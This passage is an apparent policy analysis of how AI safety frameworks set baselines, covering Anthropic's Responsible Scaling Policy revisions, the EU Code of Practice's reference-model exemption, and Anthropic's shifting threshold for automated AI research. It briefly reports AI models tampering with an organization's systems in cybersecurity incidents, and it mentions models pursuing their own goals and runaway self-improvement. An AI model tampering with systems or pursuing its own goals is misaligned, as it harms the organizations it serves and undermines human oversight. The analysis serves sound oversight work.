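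Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows arguments from marginal risk but attaches conditions to them. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk left after its safeguards, for each type of threat. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. Further rules apply if Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high:

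- If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and discuss the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.
- If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it alone.

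The policy does not define a "major" role, and the same officer decides how to interpret it. A board vote may therefore depend on how executives describe their own reasoning.

Between scheduled reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. That baseline moves up with each analysis, so a series of small improvements might never trigger the rule. The scheduled reports help because they cover every publicly deployed model, however small the latest improvement.

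The August 2026 report shows how an absolute rating can register a change in risk that a comparison between models might miss. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes AI models tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic also described its newest internal model as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than an earlier model had been. The size of that leap alone would not have shown that the overall risk had gone up.

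Anthropic's main reason for the new policy is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused to add safeguards while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

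*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment by Williams and Freund, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A company can therefore manipulate a strict limit too, if it does the measuring itself.

The problem with the collective-action argument is that every developer can make it. In the ten-release example, each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would barely reduce the total. Anthropic partly answers this with commitments that depend on where its competitors stand. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained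 this risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more burdensome to adopt.

These commitments use competitors as a reference point for raising standards, which is the opposite of the old clause. But the second applies only if *all* the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so a single one with weak safeguards would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit to it.

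Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it. The competitor clause in a footnote had already made the old commitment conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then invoked the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do, and they value the Risk Reports. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

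Williams and Freund still object to the new policy's default, though. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the default has therefore shifted from caution to going ahead. Williams and Freund also doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction as a pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open, and they think Anthropic's own argument requires it to push harder for regulation than it has.

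The critic Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointing out that the safety goals in its accompanying roadmap can change. Mowshowitz also counts the Risk Reports among the parts that matter most, since they should be candid about absolute risk even when marginal risk is small. Neither the critics nor GovAI disputes that publishing absolute risk is useful. But the policy sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do. If the policy applied to the ten releases above, the reports would show the yearly risk climbing to 2.1%, and every release could still go ahead.

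### Baselines with a date

Setting the baseline at a past date could keep it from moving, because later releases can't change what AI could do then. Anthropic uses a dated baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a potentially catastrophic weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

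Comparing each new model with the AI of 2023, rather than with its predecessor, makes gradual progress visible. Suppose a specialist contributes ten steps, none of which the AI of 2023 could do, and each new model can do two more of them than the last. The fifth model can do all ten and so replaces the specialist, but comparing each model with its predecessor would only ever show a gain of two steps.

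Even if a threshold uses a fixed date, its other parts can change. Anthropic revised this one in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Such revisions can be improvements, but a reader who wants to know whether models have become more dangerous would need results under both the old and new wording.

A 2023 baseline can also mean either the world as it was in 2023 or today's world with only the AI of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum objects that fixed historical standards ignore changes in threats that have nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, building a weapon becomes easier with or without a new model. An evaluator who compared today's world with the actual world of 2023 would wrongly attribute this change to the model. Holding only the AI at its 2023 level avoids the problem, and Anthropic's footnote is closer to this second meaning. But that world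 doesn't exist, so evaluators have to construct it.

This comparison is likely to get harder as people forget how to work without newer AI. Suppose that 10% of biology students in 2023 could complete a planning task with the tools of the time, and 30% can with a new model, so the model appears to triple their success rate. A few years later, students who have always relied on newer models might manage only 5% with the old tools, and a new trial would show a sixfold improvement from the same model. Contamination could instead make the improvement look smaller. If the comparison group can search a web full of AI-written guides, 15% might succeed, and the model would appear only to double the success rate.

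These figures are hypothetical, but they show why the ratio alone is hard to interpret. The sixfold figure may be right for present-day attackers who have also lost their old skills, while the threefold figure better describes how much the danger has grown since 2023. The success rate with the model is 30% in every case. If evaluators publish that rate alongside the comparison group's, readers can see whether the model or the baseline has changed.

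Evaluators can preserve some of the baseline by keeping detailed records of how people performed before newer models arrived, including the instructions, time limits and scoring, so they can repeat the tasks with those models. They can also archive downloadable models from 2023 and save copies of the reference material available then. The strongest models of that year are harder to preserve because they ran on their developers' servers, and outsiders depend on those companies to keep them available.

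Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. For work done with Mythos 5.2, for example, graders estimated how many working days it would take to reproduce it without the model. These estimates depend on experience of working without AI, which fewer experts will have over time. Younger graders may make the mistake Pauly saw in fisheries science and treat the tools they had early in their careers as normal.

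## Reference models and capability thresholds written into rules

Companies choose the baselines in their own safety frameworks, but the European Union has written one into its rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and limit "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they meet this duty. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter lets a developer do less for a new model if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".

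Both statuses apply to one systemic risk at a time. A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
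- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, and if no known difference between the two could be expected to materially raise the risk. The developer may ignore negligible errors in the scores and minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

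The developer of a model with this status doesn't need an independent outside evaluation before release, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model has the status for every risk the developer identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months. The developer must still identify the risks, test the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and justify both statuses to the AI Office.

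### Whether small increases can build up

Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a test of laboratory skills, and the developer treats a gain of up to 2 points as minor and exempts models on that basis. If each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth could score 60% without any comparison showing a gain of more than 2 points. If only the first model could be the reference, no exempted model could score above 42%.

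The Code seems to block the chain, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the Code. Measure 1.2 divides this assessment into four steps: identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them if they aren't. The analysis includes model evaluations, and Appendix 3 adds outside evaluation, so a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the full assessment.

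The better reading of the Code is that an exempted model cannot be the next reference, although the Code never states this outright. Under Appendix 2, if a reference loses its status, a developer that relied on it may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. That phrase makes little sense if the exempted model had already completed the assessment. Signatories must also interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer could object that Appendix 3 requires outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe, so an exempted model has met all the Code's requirements. Measure 1.2 doesn't mention outside evaluation either. Adding one sentence to the Code would settle the question.

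Measure 1.2 leaves a narrower loophole. A developer need not repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and under the Code, one model can have many versions. A developer could therefore reuse an old outside evaluation for an updated version, treat the assessment as complete, and use that version as a reference model. The Code does not limit how many updates one evaluation can cover, as long as the evaluation is still appropriate.

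The reference can also move legitimately. A developer whose next model scores 50% can put it through the full assessment, and if the risks are acceptable, the model becomes a new reference. This is safer than a chain of comparisons because the decision depends on criteria for acceptable risk rather than on the previous model, though the developer writes those criteria and can revise them.

### At least as good as what exists

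The transport principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") avoids the build-up by allowing no increase at all. If system C is at least as safe as B, and B is at least as safe as A, then C is at least as safe as A, however long the chain. This stops being true once the rule allows each system to be slightly worse:

$$R_n\le R_{n-1}+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } n\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_n\le R_0+n\varepsilon$$

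Here R is the risk of each system and ε is the permitted increase. With GAMAB, ε is zero, so the limit never rises.

The word "globally" also lets transport designers offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. A driverless metro with slightly more door accidents can pass if it has far fewer collisions. The EU Code is stricter because it compares models separately for each systemic risk, so a lower risk of cyberattacks can't offset a higher risk of biological weapons.

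In another way, the Code is looser than GAMAB, under which a safer railway raises the standard for the next one. The Code lets a developer use any eligible model as the reference, even if it has a safer one, so a developer with several candidates can pick the most capable. Transport authorities can also compare accident records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so comparisons under the Code have to rely on benchmark scores and foreseeable scenarios.

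### Where the reference model is weak

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without any assessment under the Code. Without this exemption, no references would have existed when the Code began. The fixed date means this group can't grow. The exemption is of little use at the frontier, where models now complete much longer tasks than they did in early 2025, and no leading model could score at or below a mid-2025 model on every benchmark. It matters more for smaller, cheaper models that have caught up with the old frontier. For these, the reference may be a model that nobody ever tested properly for the risk in question. The developer only needs to have no reasonable grounds for thinking the old model's risks unacceptable, and it is less likely to have such grounds if nobody has tested for those risks.

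Even a fully assessed reference model may have had no outside evaluation. A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified ones. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

The Code has to allow for some higher benchmark scores. If two equally capable models take ten tests and chance decides which scores higher on each, the new model has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of not scoring higher on any of them. But the Code doesn't define "minor" or "material", and a large gain in capability can barely change the score on a saturated benchmark. The condition about other differences covers only known or foreseeable ones. Outside evaluators are well placed to discover unknown differences, but the exemption removes those evaluators.

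The third weak point is the time limit. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it had skipped. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks. A developer releasing at that pace could withdraw a model before the deadline without outsiders ever evaluating it.

The six-month delay is less dangerous than it looks, because the basic duties continue. The Code counts a reference model as a "similar model", and it gives a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of grounds for updating a model's report. If the developer finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model, or reduce the risks before continuing. But the postponed duties include outside evaluation, which is most useful just after a reference model has turned out to be less safe than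 its developer thought.

The Code's security rules use a reference point that moves without any assessment. A developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft under the Code if a more capable model is free to download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But each stronger free model exempts more models, whether or not its release was responsible. This resembles the competitor clauses in company frameworks, except that the exemption applies automatically.

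### A legal definition that rises with the frontier

The AI Act defines systemic risk through "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. An unchanged model can therefore fall outside the definition once better models appear. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if it is far behind the frontier by then.

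A relative definition keeps the heaviest duties on a few leading companies and saves legislators from guessing which abilities will matter. It suits risks that are new at the frontier, which society has had no time to prepare for, better than it suits a weapon recipe, which is no less dangerous when a better model can also supply it. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fixed threshold that the Commission can change.

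The Code uses a moving scale more cautiously. Developers must sort models into risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. When a model reaches the top tier, its developer must therefore define a higher one and estimate when its models will reach it. Adding a tier doesn't make the old one acceptable, but the developer decides what each tier means.

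### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One company's policy shows how much can depend on such definitions. Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that can do AI research, because such systems could speed up development beyond people's ability to evaluate it. The wording has changed several times:

| Date | What counts as crossing | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
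| March 2025 | Two levels: AI fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work, or dramatically accelerates progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Overall progress in AI capabilities doubles, not just researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
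| July 2026 | Progress doubles relative to rates without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of AI | To capture runaway self-improvement and not steady progress |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the July wording. It also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

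The February rewrite dropped the entry-level test, which depended on whether AI could do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the test, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model had met the test, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. Some of this protection survived because the company had already promised such reports for later, more capable models, and the new policy has a separate threshold for untrustworthy AI in sensitive roles.

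The April clarification distinguished between two very different amounts of automation. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' worth into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress.

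In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times the effective labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and overall progress in Anthropic's example by only about 21%. By choosing the stricter reading, Anthropic confirmed that AI would have to speed up its researchers several times over before the threshold applied.

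### A comparison with research that no longer happens

By July, the threshold no longer used the fixed period of 2018–2024. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. The second rate will often be higher than a long-run average. If the average was a 9-fold gain a year but the best sustained rate was 12-fold, the requirement rises from 81-fold (9 × 9) to 144-fold (12 × 12) a year.

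The expected rate of progress without AI is harder to estimate each year because nobody at a leading company still does research without it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems by August. Estimating how fast the company would progress without Claude requires judging how hard the remaining ideas are for people working unaided, who are now out of practice.

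A rate observed in the past avoids this problem, but only if that period was free of AI help. Suppose unaided progress is 1 unit a year, AI had already raised it to 1.2 in the comparison period, and the current rate is 2.2. Progress is now 2.2 times the unaided rate but only 1.8 times the measured baseline, so the company would conclude that it had not crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even with access to internal data, it is uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. That interval runs from well below the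 threshold to well above it. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise steady progress, while adding Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration visible. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why steady progress doesn't count

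Suppose a company used to advance by 10 units a year without AI. The easy ideas have since run out, so it would now advance by only 4 units a year without AI, but with AI it still advances by 10. Its progress is 2.5 times what it would be without AI, but no faster than before. The company has not crossed the threshold under the July wording.

Anthropic's reason, given in the policy's changelog, is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of an accelerating loop, and the trend may well continue at the same rate if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up. That is a reasonable account of what makes self-improvement dangerous. But the company in the example depends on AI for 60% of its progress, and the balance could change quickly. If a large purchase of computing power restored the underlying rate to 10 while AI still multiplied it by 2.5, progress would jump to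 25 units a year. A threshold based on dependence would have been crossed before the jump, whereas one based on speed is crossed only once someone observes or expects the acceleration.

### November 2026

In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

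Anthropic soon agreed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from November 10, shortly before the company's shares went on sale, in which Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that Anthropic observes *or expects*. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, also says the company activated part of its policy.

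Crossing the threshold has milder consequences than it might once have had. Under the current policy, Risk Reports that cover such models and have significant redactions must go to an outside reviewer, and commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour can apply, but a pause is not required in every case. A threshold's effect can therefore weaken while its wording stays strict, so both need checking whenever a policy changes.

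### Telling a correction from a loosening

The timing of a change is better evidence of its purpose than the stated reasons, because a company would give good reasons whether it was making an honest correction or getting a model past a limit. A revision made long before any model approaches a limit can't have been meant to get a particular model past it. The February rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic had reported difficulty ruling out the entry-level threshold, and the July revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed a threshold. This timing doesn't prove a motive, because people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster near the limit.

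The direction of changes can help show whether they are honest corrections, if there are enough changes to compare. The removal of the entry-level test and the April and July revisions all made the threshold harder to cross under at least one reasonable reading of the earlier text. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would do this one time in eight, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Early thresholds may also be deliberately cautious, so developers tend to relax them as they learn more. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it first had in mind for its threshold on self-replicating AI did not require stronger safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Two parts of the revised threshold also still make it easier to cross, because an expectation of faster progress is enough and AI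 need only be a plausible cause of it.

If a new definition applied only to models whose training began after its publication, a company couldn't change the definition to suit a model it had already built. Anthropic's policy doesn't require this kind of advance notice, and the company can publish a revision on the day it takes effect. The EU Code doesn't require advance notice either, but a developer must record how and why its framework changed and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

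Outside approval is also limited. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz also complains that the August report concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. METR did later review the part on automated research, but reviewing whether a company has met its threshold does not include the power to reject a new threshold.

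Four months after changing the wording, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, on the basis of future models and while trying to sell shares. It had little reason to do this if it had changed the wording only to avoid crossing the threshold. The announcement may not have been entirely voluntary, since companies must disclose important risks to investors, but it still makes the July revision look more like an attempt to define a difficult idea than a way to avoid the threshold. The removal of the entry-level test is harder to defend, because Anthropic's models were close to meeting it and Anthropic put nothing comparable in its place. Assessing each later model under both the 2025 wording and the new one would give the best evidence of whether the change had excused any of them.

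Version 3.4 is still in force, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to set out a policy on how fast AI development should proceed, alongside safeguards for individual models. Any limit on speed will need a baseline rate, which Anthropic could publish, with the data behind it, before the limit applies to a model.
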